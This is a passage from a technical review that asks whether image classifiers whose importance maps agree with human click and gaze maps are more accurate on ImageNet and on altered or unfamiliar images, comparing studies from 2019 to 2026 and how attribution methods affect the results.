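The 84 networks included members of all three families from the 2019 study, but the plots mark networks by broad class, such as "CNN" or "Transformer", and don't identify the points for Inception. The text does describe VGG16 and ResNet50, from the other two families, as near the boundary of the trade-off, which means few networks beat them on both measures.

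VGG16's 2022 result is surprising because in the 2019 study, VGG19 was barely better than a random ranking at picking out the segments people chose. VGG16 has nearly the same design, with three fewer layers, yet its agreement with people in 2022 was good for a network of its accuracy. The two studies used different human maps, images and attribution methods, so they don't directly contradict each other. But the 2019 correlation depends entirely on VGG19's low score, and the 2022 result weakens the case that this score is a fixed property of VGG networks.

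ResNet50's position near the boundary can't confirm or refute the 2019 score for "ResNet", which belongs to the Inception-ResNet-V2 hybrid.

### Recognising partly hidden photographs

In a second experiment, Fel and colleagues tested how people and networks use the important parts of an image, rather than where those parts are. They showed 199 online workers the 200 Clicktionary photographs with only some of the important parts visible. Half of the photographs show animals, and the workers had to press one of two keys to say whether a picture contained an animal.

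Software prepared each picture by growing a patch outwards from the pixel that players had marked as most important, favouring pixels with high importance. The patch covered between 1% and 100% of the important pixels. It appeared in greyscale at the centre of the screen, against a scrambled version of the photograph that had no recognisable shapes. Workers saw the picture for 400 milliseconds and had 150 more to answer, though the supplement also gives a total limit of 650 milliseconds. This deliberate time pressure limits people mostly to the first pass of information through the visual system, which is the stage that these networks resemble most.

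The networks classified the same pictures. If a network's top choice among the 1,000 ImageNet categories was any kind of animal, its answer counted as "animal". The researchers then divided each accuracy by the accuracy on complete pictures, since the time limit prevented people from scoring perfectly even on those. This produced two curves showing how accuracy rises as more of the object appears, one for people and one for the network. Fel, Felipe and colleagues, in the supplement *Aligning human and machine vision*, score the similarity of the curves as

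$$\text{similarity} = -\log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(h_k - m_k)^2\Big)$$

where $h_k$ and $m_k$ are the adjusted accuracies of people and the network at visibility level $k$, and $K$ is the number of levels. If a network differs from people by 10 percentage points at every level, the average squared difference is 0.01 and the score is 4.6 with natural logarithms. Halving the gap to 5 points raises the score to 6.0.

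This measure also showed a trade-off with ImageNet accuracy, and BagNet33 was the closest to people. That is surprising because BagNet33 examines small 33×33-pixel patches separately and adds up the evidence, ignoring how the patches fit together. It could therefore respond to a face with its parts rearranged much as it would to a normal face. Its high score means that its accuracy rises at a similar rate to people's as more of the object appears, but two very different ways of recognising objects could produce similar rates.

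Agreement on the maps only roughly predicts how similar a network is to people on this test. Across the networks, ClickMe agreement correlated with similarity at 0.51, explaining about a quarter of the variation. Clicktionary agreement correlated at 0.21, too weak to distinguish from zero, even though the Clicktionary maps determined which parts of the images were visible. Agreement on even perfect importance maps would therefore miss much of what makes a network's recognition similar to a person's.

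### Hundreds of networks in 2025

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, extended the comparison to timm, a public library of networks from about a decade of computer vision. It includes transformers and networks that had learned from huge collections of internet images. Every network had its final training on ImageNet. The researchers also measured accuracy on a relabelled version of ImageNet that accepts several correct answers for a photograph with several objects. On that test, 111 networks matched the accuracy of five people who had spent a year being tested on the same images, and four exceeded it. The 111 networks were 30% of the set, which implies a total of about 370.

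Agreement with the ClickMe maps rose with accuracy up to a Wide ResNet-50, a ResNet with more filters in each layer. This network had gone through adversarial training, in which the training images include small changes designed to fool the network. Among more accurate networks, agreement with people fell as accuracy rose, and Linsley and colleagues describe the drop as steep. They attribute it to the networks' use of background textures, global image statistics and even labels printed in the photographs.

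The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is mainly example maps. In some, a transformer relies on watermarks and backgrounds. A few examples aren't enough to establish how much of the fall comes from such cues, or whether those cues help only on ImageNet.

The 2025 result isn't an independent replication. Drew Linsley and Thomas Serre worked on both papers, the human maps come from the same game, and both comparisons use gradients. A problem with the clicks or with gradients could therefore affect both curves in the same way.

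Linsley and colleagues report a similar rise and fall in data from monkeys. Researchers recorded neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a brain region important for recognising objects, and tested how well each network's activity predicted the recordings. The best predictions improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, then got worse. At their peak, they explained roughly half of the variation in the neural responses. Predicting neural responses is a different task from selecting the same image parts as people, but it doesn't involve clicks or gradients, so the result makes it less likely that the fall in agreement with people is purely an artefact of either.

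### Why the peak moved

DenseNet121 had the highest agreement in the 2022 study, and an adversarially trained Wide ResNet-50 had the highest in 2025. Linsley and colleagues don't explain the change. The earlier study also included adversarially trained networks, among them a ResNet50, so their absence can't be the reason. But the 2025 study tested many more networks, and the Wide ResNet-50 may not have been in the earlier set. Adversarial training also varies in strength, so two adversarially trained networks can produce quite different gradients.

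The 2022 scores also used gradients directly, with smoothing only for the illustrations, whereas the 2025 scores used smoothed gradients. If half of the variation in a network's map were random noise from pixel to pixel, a true correlation of 0.40 with the human map would fall to about 0.28. Averaging each pixel with three neighbours would cut the noise to a quarter and raise the correlation to about 0.36, provided the useful part of the map varied slowly enough to survive the averaging.

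Smoothing can therefore raise scores without changing what a network uses. But it doesn't easily explain why an adversarially trained network now scores highest. Adversarial training already tends to produce cleaner gradients, so smoothing should raise ordinary networks' scores more. It seems more likely that the top network changed because the set of networks was different, and that smoothing contributed to the higher level of agreement.

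The size of the increase is also uncertain because the two papers describe agreement differently. DenseNet121's 38% is a correlation expressed as a share of the noise ceiling, while Linsley and colleagues write that their best network captured about 50% of the variance in human maps. If they mean variance literally, their network's correlation is about 0.71, since variance explained is the square of the correlation, and DenseNet121's 0.38 would be only 14% of variance. If they mean 50% of the noise ceiling, the increase is just 12 points.

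The peak is too uncertain to treat a particular accuracy, such as 75%, as the point where agreement stops helping. The fall among the strongest networks is better supported because it appears in both studies.

### How a few older networks can suggest a steady rise

A curve that rises and then falls can produce a positive correlation in a small sample. A simplified example is a straight line rising from BagNet33 (63% accuracy, 22% agreement) to DenseNet121 (75%, 38%), followed by another falling to ConvNeXt (85.8%, 22%). Real networks scatter widely around any such curve.

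Suppose someone in an earlier year compared three networks with accuracies of 65%, 75% and 77%. On this curve, their agreement would be 24.7%, 38% and 35%. The correlation between accuracy and agreement would be 0.93, even though the best network is already past the peak, because the weakest network is far below the other two on both measures. Adding a modern network with 85.8% accuracy and 22% agreement would change the correlation to about −0.11.

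The 2019 study had a similar structure, with one weak network and two stronger ones close together, but the curve doesn't reproduce its result. From the accuracies on the older Keras page, the curve predicts agreement with people of 34.9% for VGG19, 32.4% for Inception-V3 and 30.0% for Inception-ResNet-V2. In the study, though, VGG had by far the lowest agreement.

The peak would have to be at an accuracy above about 77.6% for both stronger networks to score higher than VGG on this kind of curve, which is possible given how uncertain the peak's position is. Even then, the curve would predict only a modest advantage for the stronger networks, while the 2019 study found a much larger gap in p@5 on easy images, 0.89 to 0.43. The rise and fall explains why results from a few older networks don't reliably predict results for newer ones, but something else must explain most of VGG's low score in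 2019. The different attribution method is a strong candidate.

### Comparing networks with gaze

Eye tracking provides a check that doesn't rely on clicks. *Understanding More about Human and Machine Attention in Deep Neural Networks* (Lai, Khan and colleagues, 2019) compares human gaze with attention in AlexNet (the winner of the 2012 ImageNet contest), VGG16 and ResNet50. Its most relevant experiment is on fine-grained classification, which here meant telling 60 kinds of bird apart. The experiment used 1,882 photographs and gaze data from five people, who studied pairs of birds of different kinds and then decided which of the two kinds a new bird was.

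This experiment used attention maps rather than the gradient maps above. For the plain networks, the researchers added up the squared responses of all the feature maps in a late layer at each position. The result shows where the layer responds strongly, but not whether those responses affect the answer. Other versions had an extra module that learned to strengthen some positions and weaken others. A "softmax" module divides a fixed total weight among the positions, while a "sigmoid" module gives each position its own weight between 0 and 1. In a further version, the researchers trained the module to match human gaze.

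Lai and colleagues scored agreement in two ways that allow for people's tendency to look at the centre of a picture. Information gain measures how much better the map predicts gaze than a baseline does:

$$\mathrm{IG} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2\frac{p(x_i)}{b(x_i)}$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are the places where people looked, $p$ is the probability the map gives to each place, and $b$ is the probability from the baseline, such as a map that favours the centre. A score of 1 means the map typically gives these places twice the baseline's probability. Shuffled AUC (s-AUC) is the chance that a map gives a higher value to a place people looked at in this photograph than to a place they looked at in other photographs. An s-AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

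| Network | Version | Accuracy, % | IG | s-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | plain | 22.3 | 0.250 | 0.669 |
| AlexNet | softmax | 24.4 | 0.389 | 0.676 |
| AlexNet | sigmoid | 23.5 | 0.386 | 0.671 |
| AlexNet | trained on gaze | 24.7 | 0.456 | 0.678 |
| VGG16 | plain | 40.9 | 0.590 | 0.692 |
| VGG16 | softmax | 42.6 | 0.615 | 0.683 |
| VGG16 | sigmoid | 42.3 | 0.612 | 0.687 |
| VGG16 | trained on gaze | 43.0 | 0.703 | 0.674 |
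| ResNet50 | plain | 53.4 | 0.410 | 0.692 |
| ResNet50 | softmax | 54.8 | 0.314 | 0.674 |
| ResNet50 | sigmoid | 55.0 | 0.157 | 0.666 |
| ResNet50 | trained on gaze | 55.3 | 0.690 | 0.654 |

In every version, ResNet50 is the most accurate network, but VGG16 is closer to human gaze by information gain. The correlation between accuracy and information gain is 0.57 across the three plain networks, −0.13 across the softmax versions and −0.40 across the sigmoid versions. The same three architectures can therefore support or contradict the 2019 claim, depending on a small design choice.

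Lai and colleagues conclude that performance on this task improves as a network's attention gets closer to people's. Information gain supports this among the four versions of AlexNet and among the four versions of VGG16. It doesn't for ResNet50, where the sigmoid version is the second most accurate but has by far the lowest information gain. By s-AUC, the more accurate a version of VGG16 or ResNet50 is, the less it agrees with gaze.

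Training on gaze is a separate question from the correlation across networks. Here it improved accuracy by only 0.3 to 0.4 points over the best version without gaze training, which is three or four of the 982 test images. The researchers also cropped every photograph to the bird, removing most of the background, so the experiment is a poor test of whether training on human gaze can keep a network from relying on shortcuts such as habitat.

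Their other two tasks were outlining the most noticeable objects in a photograph and recognising actions in video. On one of the two outlining datasets, the plain networks' accuracy and agreement with gaze both rose from AlexNet to VGG16 to ResNet50. But the most noticeable objects are the ones that draw the eye, so gaze is close to being the correct answer. The video task used different architectures, and training on gaze brought little consistent benefit. Neither task was image classification, and the results provide little evidence about whether agreement should predict accuracy at naming objects.

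### Newer vision transformers

*Capability ≠ Interpretability*, a more recent paper, compares six vision transformers by how easily people can understand them, a related but different property. The models, which include DINOv3 and SigLIP, are called foundation models because people adapt them to many tasks. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to split each network's internal activity into simpler components, then tested how well people could make sense of those components. They analysed 13,400 responses from 377 participants.

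The foundation models were consistently harder to understand than two transformers trained on labelled images, but ease of understanding didn't correlate with performance on any benchmark in the study. With only six networks, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship in either direction. The result doesn't support a general link between human-like features and performance. It also doesn't test agreement directly, because a network with components that people understand easily could still rely on parts of the image that people would ignore.

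## Does agreement predict accuracy on altered or unfamiliar images?

A limited search found no study that compares agreement with human importance maps to out-of-distribution accuracy across many networks. Researchers have instead studied related properties, such as whether a network's importance map falls on the object, whether the network relies on shape or texture, and whether it makes the same mistakes as people. Most of these properties predict out-of-distribution accuracy weakly or inconsistently, and none of them is the same as agreement with human maps.

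### Why ImageNet accuracy is a weak test

The argument that agreement protects against shortcuts is hard to test on ImageNet, because a shortcut also works on validation photographs from the same source as the training ones. Suppose 90% of wolf photographs contain snow and only 10% of husky photographs do, with equal numbers of each. A network that uses only snow scores 90% on new photographs from this source, while one that uses the animals' faces scores 85%. If half the wolves and half the huskies stood in snow, the first network would score 50% and the second would still score 85%.

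Several test sets use altered or unfamiliar images to expose such problems. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and other corruptions to ImageNet's validation photographs. ObjectNet contains new photographs of household objects from unusual angles and in unusual places. ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that an ordinary network misclassified. Researchers also test networks on adversarial examples, which are images deliberately altered to cause errors.

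The type of change matters for the shortcut argument. Blurring a photograph of a wolf leaves the snow in place, so a network that relies on snow might still do quite well. ObjectNet shows objects outside their usual surroundings, so it is a much better test of whether a network relies on background. If the argument is right, agreement should predict accuracy on ObjectNet better than accuracy on blurred or attacked images. But most of the evidence is about distorted and attacked images.

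### Agreement has to add something to ImageNet accuracy

Even a strong correlation between agreement and out-of-distribution accuracy could be uninformative. Taori and colleagues (2020) and Miller and colleagues (2021) found that in-distribution accuracy already predicts out-of-distribution accuracy well across many networks. Anything that rises with ImageNet accuracy will therefore tend to rise with accuracy on unfamiliar images. To be a useful predictor, agreement has to predict differences in out-of-distribution accuracy between networks with the same ImageNet accuracy.

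The partial correlation measures this. It takes the part of each network's agreement that ImageNet accuracy doesn't predict, takes the same part of its out-of-distribution accuracy, and correlates the two:

$$r_{AO\cdot I} = \frac{r_{AO} - r_{AI}\,r_{IO}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AI}^2)(1-r_{IO}^2)}}$$

Here $A$ is agreement, $O$ is out-of-distribution accuracy and $I$ is ImageNet accuracy. As an invented example, suppose agreement correlates at 0.6 with both kinds of accuracy, and the two kinds of accuracy correlate with each other at 0.9. Then

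$$r_{AO\cdot I} = \frac{0.6 - 0.6 \times 0.9}{\sqrt{(1-0.36)(1-0.81)}} = \frac{0.06}{0.349} \approx 0.17$$

Almost all of the 0.6 correlation between agreement and out-of-distribution accuracy comes from ImageNet accuracy. Controlling for ImageNet accuracy leaves a partial correlation of 0.17, which explains about 3% of the remaining variation and would need about 130 networks to be significant at the 5% level. The partial correlation would change sign, to −0.11, if agreement correlated with out-of-distribution accuracy at 0.5 instead of 0.6.

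Adjusting for ImageNet accuracy can also reveal a positive link between agreement and accuracy on unfamiliar images. Fel and colleagues found that, among strong networks, agreement with the ClickMe maps falls as ImageNet accuracy rises, a result that also appears in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025). Suppose agreement correlated at −0.4 with ImageNet accuracy and −0.2 with out-of-distribution accuracy, and the two kinds of accuracy still correlated at 0.9. The partial correlation between agreement and out-of-distribution accuracy, controlling for ImageNet accuracy, would be +0.40. Networks that agreed more with people would tend to do slightly worse on unfamiliar images overall, but better than other networks with the same ImageNet accuracy. So the trade-off on ImageNet doesn't show whether agreement predicts accuracy on unfamiliar images.

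### Twelve networks under attack

In *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022) studied how test accuracy, out-of-distribution accuracy and the quality of importance maps are related. They applied nine attribution methods to 12 convolutional networks. Ten were ordinary and adversarially trained versions of five architectures. The other two were ResNet-50s trained with AdvProp, which uses a mix of ordinary and adversarial images.

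The study measured out-of-distribution accuracy only under an adversarial attack called projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack changes the image in seven small steps, using the network's gradients to choose directions that should increase its error. The study therefore doesn't show how the networks would do on corrupted photographs or on ObjectNet.

The measure of map quality also differs from agreement. ImageNet includes boxes that people drew around the objects. Nourelahi and colleagues turned each importance map into a box of its own, then divided the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover together. A map passes if the result is above 0.5, and the box score is the percentage of maps that pass. (A simpler version, the Pointing Game, checks only whether the most important pixel is inside the human box.)

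A box marks the whole object, but people often select only part of it. If a network's map covers just a husky's face, and the face fills a fifth of the box around the dog, the overlap is 0.2 and the map fails, even though the face may be exactly what people would click. In that case, a map spread evenly over the dog's face, body and legs would match human selections less well but would pass. The box score can detect reliance on the background, but it can't show whether the network selects the same parts of the object as people do.

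The table gives the results for photographs that the networks classified correctly, with box scores averaged over eight attribution methods.

| Architecture | Training | ImageNet accuracy, % | Accuracy under attack, % | Box score, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ordinary | 56.6 | 0.2 | 43.8 |
| AlexNet | adversarial | 39.8 | 22.3 | 41.8 |
| GoogLeNet | ordinary | 69.8 | 0.1 | 50.9 |
| GoogLeNet | adversarial | 50.9 | 31.2 | 52.6 |
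| MobileNet-v2 | ordinary | 71.9 | 0.0 | 50.3 |
| MobileNet-v2 | adversarial | 50.4 | 29.7 | 50.7 |
| DenseNet-161 | ordinary | 77.1 | 0.5 | 45.7 |
| DenseNet-161 | adversarial | 66.1 | 41.8 | 52.1 |
| ResNet-50 | ordinary | 76.2 | 0.4 | 46.1 |
| ResNet-50 | adversarial | 56.3 | 36.1 | 53.3 |
| ResNet-50 | AdvProp, 1 attack step | 77.3 | 69.0 | 50.1 |
| ResNet-50 | AdvProp, 5 attack steps | 77.0 | 73.6 | 48.1 |

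Across the 12 networks, the box score's rank correlation is −0.20 with ImageNet accuracy and 0.27 with accuracy under attack. Adjusting for ImageNet accuracy raises the second correlation only to 0.30, because the two kinds of accuracy are almost unrelated in this group. With 12 networks, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.59 to be significant at the 5% level, so these results are consistent with either no relationship or a fairly strong one.

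The AdvProp networks lower the second correlation, but their measured accuracy under attack may be too high. One of them loses only about 3 points when attacked. PGD relies on the network's gradients, and Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, warn that it can overstate robustness when those gradients are misleading. Without the two AdvProp networks, the correlation is 0.53, still below the 0.65 needed with ten networks.

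Comparing the two versions of each architecture is more informative. Adversarial training raised the box score in four of the five architectures and accuracy under attack in all five, but it lowered ImageNet accuracy by 11 to 21 points. We would expect this pattern if attention to the object helped with altered images but not with ImageNet. However, Nourelahi and colleagues found a significant improvement in box scores only for gradient-based maps, not for Grad-CAM or methods that hide parts of the image. So the networks may have selected much the same features as before, and the higher scores may have come only from the cleaner gradients that adversarial training produces.

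### Tests that use human importance maps

Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024) made the closest large comparison with human maps in *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* They combined ClickMe agreement scores with results from Brain-Score, a collection of tests that mostly measure how closely networks match the brains and behaviour of people and monkeys. Across the 42 networks with a full set of scores, ClickMe agreement did not correlate significantly with any other measure.

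This is weaker than it sounds, because Ahlert and colleagues tested many pairs of measures at once and so required a p-value below 0.0009. With 42 networks, that means a correlation of about 0.49 or more, so a correlation of 0.4 would not have counted as significant. The comparison is also mainly between different kinds of human-likeness, so it is only indirect evidence about accuracy. It does suggest that a network that is human-like in some other way won't necessarily be human-like in its feature selection. The measures were only loosely related overall, with an average correlation of 0.198 across 80 networks and 69 measures. The two networks with the best overall Brain-Score results ranked only 71st and 75th for similarity to the brain.

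A more controlled experiment keeps the architecture fixed. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, trained 11 versions of a Wide ResNet that differ in how much they learn about images as well as labels. An ordinary classifier learns only $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of label $y$ given image $x$. These networks can also learn $p(x)$, how probable the image itself is. Training maximises

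$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_D + \alpha\, c\,\mathcal{L}_G$$

where $\mathcal{L}_D$ rewards correct labels, $\mathcal{L}_G$ rewards a good model of the images, and $c$ keeps the two on a comparable scale. At $\alpha = 0$ the network is a pure classifier, and at $\alpha = 1$ it learns only about the images.

Agreement with the ClickMe maps was highest at $\alpha = 0.3$. On distorted photographs, the networks' errors were most like people's at a higher value, around 0.5 to 0.6. As $\alpha$ increased between these values, the networks' errors became more human-like while their feature selection became less so, even though the architecture was the same.

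Chang Ortega and colleagues also measured these networks' accuracy on the distorted photographs, which would allow a direct test, but their main results don't relate that accuracy to ClickMe agreement. Even if the two did correlate, it would be hard to say why, because the 11 networks vary along a single setting that changes shape preference, error patterns and classification ability together with the maps. The study also shares an author, Thomas Serre, with the earlier ClickMe comparisons, so it isn't fully independent of them.

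### Does a preference for shape help?

Shape bias is the best-studied alternative. Researchers measure it with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. It is the share of answers that match the shape, out of those that match either the shape or the texture. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested a ResNet-50 that classified 14.4% of pictures by shape and 47.7% by texture. Its shape bias was 14.4/(14.4 + 47.7), or about 23%. People score about 96%. Shape bias differs from feature selection, since a network can use either the shape or the texture of the same region.

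Two studies found opposite relationships between shape bias and ImageNet accuracy. Hermann and colleagues compared 16 high-performing networks trained with the same settings and found that those with more shape bias were more accurate. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared different training methods on a single architecture and found that accuracy fell steadily as shape bias rose. The two results are compatible if better architectures tend to raise both shape bias and accuracy, while training methods that push a given network towards shape make it give up useful texture cues. Training for shape is therefore unlikely to improve accuracy, even though the more shape-biased networks in the first study were more accurate.

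Shape bias is not a general predictor of out-of-distribution accuracy either. Gavrikov and Keuper write that their results extend an earlier finding that greater shape bias doesn't itself cause better performance on ImageNet-C. On several other tests, adversarially trained networks followed a different trend from the rest. Adversarially trained networks with a shape bias of about 0.5 did best against attacks and on images that show familiar objects without their usual textures. Humans have a far higher shape bias, so the networks with the most human-like shape bias did not do best on these tests.

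Hoak and colleagues found a stronger link between shape bias and resistance to attacks. They compared 118 networks on 106 Brain-Score tests and measured accuracy under AutoAttack, which combines four attacks so that misleading gradients alone can't make a network look robust. Average similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in accuracy under attack (a correlation of about 0.36). Average similarity to human behaviour explained 7%, and only for the weakest attack. Many individual behavioural tests correlated negatively with accuracy under the stronger attacks.

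Tests of shape bias were among the strongest individual predictors, along with tests of how well a network predicts brain responses to textured images. Hoak and colleagues describe the whole group as measuring selectivity for texture, but the shape tests give higher scores to networks that answer by shape. The correlations are not adjusted for ImageNet accuracy. With 106 predictors to pick from, a few strong correlations are also likely by chance, so the ranking of individual tests needs to be confirmed on other networks.

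### Similarity judgements

Researchers can also compare networks with people by which images each treats as alike. In a common version, people pick the odd one out of three photographs, and researchers check whether the network's internal activity predicts the choice. Some of the more encouraging evidence that human-likeness in general helps comes from Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), who, according to Hoak and colleagues, found that more human-like networks were more robust to changes in the source of the images and to ImageNet-A.

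That result doesn't transfer to importance maps. A person and a network could both judge a husky to be more like a wolf than like a kimono, even if the person relies on the husky's face and the network on its fur. Ahlert and colleagues also found no significant correlation between ClickMe agreement and scores on the odd-one-out test. The two kinds of human-likeness could therefore relate to accuracy quite differently.

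### Shared errors

Error consistency measures whether a network and a person get the same images wrong. The usual score is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the overlap expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images that both get right or both get wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. If each is right on 80% of images, then by chance both would be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.68. If they actually match on 80% of images, κ = 0.12/0.32 ≈ 0.38, close to the 0.39 that Chang Ortega and colleagues report between people.

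Kappa (κ) is an awkward predictor of accuracy because it limits the scores of networks that are better than people. If a person is right on 80% of images and a network on 95%, they can match on at most 85%, when the person also misses every image the network misses. They would match on 77% if their errors were independent, so κ can't exceed 0.08/0.23 ≈ 0.35. Some fall in error consistency among very accurate networks would therefore be automatic, whichever image features they use.

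The severity of the distortion also changes which networks look human-like. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed responses to 65 combinations of distortion and strength. They placed these on one scale by how much each lowered human accuracy, and excluded those that reduced people to guessing. They then averaged kappa with a second score, which measures how often a network and a person give the same wrong answer.

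On mild distortions, convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers did, although the transformers were often at least as accurate. On severe distortions, the transformers made the more human-like errors, and the error consistency of convolutional networks fell almost to zero under blur and noise. Pooling all the distortions would hide this reversal. Networks trained on images with accompanying text were the most consistent across both levels. Xu and colleagues didn't test whether shared errors predict accuracy, but the transformers' results on mild distortions show that a group of networks can be accurate on altered images without failing in human-like ways.

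Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that two of four adversarially trained networks classified differently. For each picture, they adjusted the generator's input until one network classified the picture as, say, a lion and another as a container ship. Sixty people then chose between the two categories, with ten people judging each picture.

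Each of the four networks matched people's choices 49 to 51% of the time, no better than chance, on pictures designed to make it disagree with another network. A person's choice matched that of the majority of other participants about 86% of the time, so the pictures did mean something to people. They were an unusually hard test because they targeted the networks' own weaknesses. Seventeen other robust networks that had no role in making the pictures did better, matching people 61 to 73% of the time on the same 1,008 pictures.

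Among those 17 networks, Reznik and colleagues found no significant relationship between matching people's choices and accuracy on either clean or attacked ImageNet images. But the study could easily have missed a moderate link. All 17 came from the top of a ranking of robust networks, which narrows the range of accuracies, and with so few networks a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.48 to be significant, even before correcting for multiple tests. The study also compares only final answers, so it doesn't measure feature selection.

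## Does the answer depend on how the network is explained?

The answer depends largely on how the network is explained. Agreement scores compare the parts of an image that people use with the parts that an attribution method identifies as important to the network. A low score can therefore mean that the network relies on different parts than people do, or that the method describes the network badly. The quality of attribution methods also varies with a network's architecture and training, so their errors can change which networks look most human-like instead of lowering all the scores equally.

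### SHAP's incomplete rankings

Zhang and colleagues list a problem of this kind among the limitations of their 2019 study. SHAP scored nearly all 50 segments of an image with VGG, but fewer with Inception and ResNet. The researchers put the unscored segments in random order. They attribute the difference to the two smaller networks focusing on fewer segments.

This seems to conflict with the nearly equal segment counts they report for the three networks, about 18 on easy images. But those counts include only segments with a positive SHAP score, so both can be true if most of VGG's other 32 segments have negative scores, while many of Inception's and ResNet's score exactly zero.

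The random ordering can't explain VGG's low agreement. With about 18 positive segments per image, it would rarely change a network's top five or top ten, so it has little effect on p@5 and p@10. It does pull Kendall's tau towards zero for Inception and ResNet, but they had the higher values, so if anything the study understates their gap with VGG.

The zeros are still a concern because an exact SHAP value is zero only if a segment's contributions average to zero, which should be rare in a network that processes the whole photograph. Large numbers of zeros more likely come from how the software estimated the values. If so, the estimation worked differently for VGG than for the other two networks, and VGG's near-chance agreement could have the same cause. VGG16's good result under gradients in the 2022 comparison fits this explanation, and running a second attribution method on the same 300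 images would test it.

### Four networks under two methods

Morrison, Mehra and Perer (2023), in *Shared Interest...Sometimes*, tested directly whether the attribution method changes the ranking. They compared two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and EfficientNet B6, with two transformers of comparable size and accuracy, Swin and CaiT. They used 100 ImageNet photographs from 20 categories, with masks that combine the regions several people had marked as important. They computed each network's attribution maps with Grad-CAM and XRAI, a gradient-based method that scores whole regions instead of single pixels.

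They measured agreement with the overlap scores from *Shared Interest* (2021). The main one is intersection over union (IoU), the ratio of shared to total area that Nourelahi and colleagues applied to boxes. Here, the two areas are the pixels marked as important in the network's map and those that people marked.

| Network | Type | IoU with XRAI | IoU with Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet B6 | convolutional | 0.221 | 0.189 |
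| ResNet-101 | convolutional | 0.197 | 0.216 |
| CaiT | transformer | 0.082 | 0.101 |
| Swin | transformer | 0.079 | 0.264 |

For the same networks and photographs, Swin has the lowest agreement under XRAI and the highest under Grad-CAM. People had marked 26% of the pixels that XRAI selected for Swin, compared with 51% of those that Grad-CAM selected.

Morrison and colleagues write in their abstract that convolutional networks agree with people more than transformers do under XRAI, and that the opposite holds under Grad-CAM. Their results support only the first claim. Under XRAI, both convolutional networks are well ahead of both transformers. Under Grad-CAM, the convolutional networks average 0.20 and the transformers 0.18, because CaiT is still far behind. Only Swin is ahead of the convolutional networks, and its lead is statistically significant over EfficientNet but not over ResNet-101.

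The table also allows a rough estimate of how much the method matters. We can write the score of network $n$ under method $m$ as

$$A_{nm} = \mu + a_n + b_m + c_{nm}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_n$ is the network's own effect, $b_m$ is the method's effect on all networks, and $c_{nm}$ is whatever is specific to that pairing. Of the variation among these eight scores, about 49% belongs to the networks, 13% to the methods and 38% to the pairings. The method's general effect is harmless, since a method that raises every network's score equally leaves the ranking alone. The pairing effect can reorder the networks, and here it is over three-quarters as large as the differences between the networks themselves.

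Eight averages are too few to estimate these shares precisely, and Morrison and colleagues call their work preliminary. They also note that the "last layer" from which Grad-CAM takes its feature maps is ambiguous in some architectures, and they limit their conclusion about Grad-CAM to the layers they chose. Swin's result might have changed again with a different layer.

### Why some networks have smoother gradients

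Training can change a network's gradients without much changing how it classifies ordinary photographs. Suppose a network's score for "husky" depends on two patterns. One is a husky's face, whose strength in the picture is $a$, and the other is a faint checkerboard of light and dark pixels, whose strength is $b$:

$$S = 2a + 3b$$

In ordinary photographs, $a$ varies between −1 and 1, while $b$ stays between −0.01 and 0.01, so the face can shift the score by up to 2 and the checkerboard by only 0.03. But the gradient gives the face a weight of 2 and the checkerboard a weight of 3, regardless of how much each pattern varies, so the importance map looks mostly like pixel noise.

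Now suppose an attacker can change the picture by a small amount $\varepsilon$. The most damaging change goes directly against the gradient, and lowers the score by $\varepsilon$ times the gradient's length:

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} S(x+\delta) = S(x) - \varepsilon\,\|\nabla S\|$$

If the two patterns are perpendicular and have unit length, the gradient's length is $\sqrt{2^2+3^2} \approx 3.6$, and an attack with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ lowers the score by 1.8 points. If the network dropped the checkerboard and used $S = 2a$, the same attack would lower the score by 1.0. Adversarial training trains the network to classify attacked pictures correctly, so it favours dropping the checkerboard, which adds at most 0.03 points on an ordinary photograph but lets the attack lower the score by a further 0.8.

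The new gradient marks only the face, so agreement with people would rise sharply. But the change behind this rise hardly matters for recognising ordinary huskies. The two versions' scores on ordinary photographs never differ by more than 0.03, and the two would label nearly all of these photographs the same way.

Real adversarial training does more than this. It also lowers ImageNet accuracy considerably, so some of the increase in agreement may come from a real change in feature selection. But the example shows why a high gradient-based score is hard to interpret for an adversarially trained network, such as the Wide ResNet-50 at the peak of the 2025 agreement curve. The example is also consistent with Nourelahi and colleagues' finding that adversarial training significantly improved only gradient-based maps.

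### A network with a limit on its gradient

Researchers can also build the smoothness into the network. A function is 1-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than its input does:

$$|f(x) - f(z)| \le \|x - z\|$$

In an ordinary network, tiny changes to the pixels can produce large changes in the score. In *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022) prevent this by constraining every layer so that it never amplifies a difference between inputs. The network as a whole then can't amplify one either.

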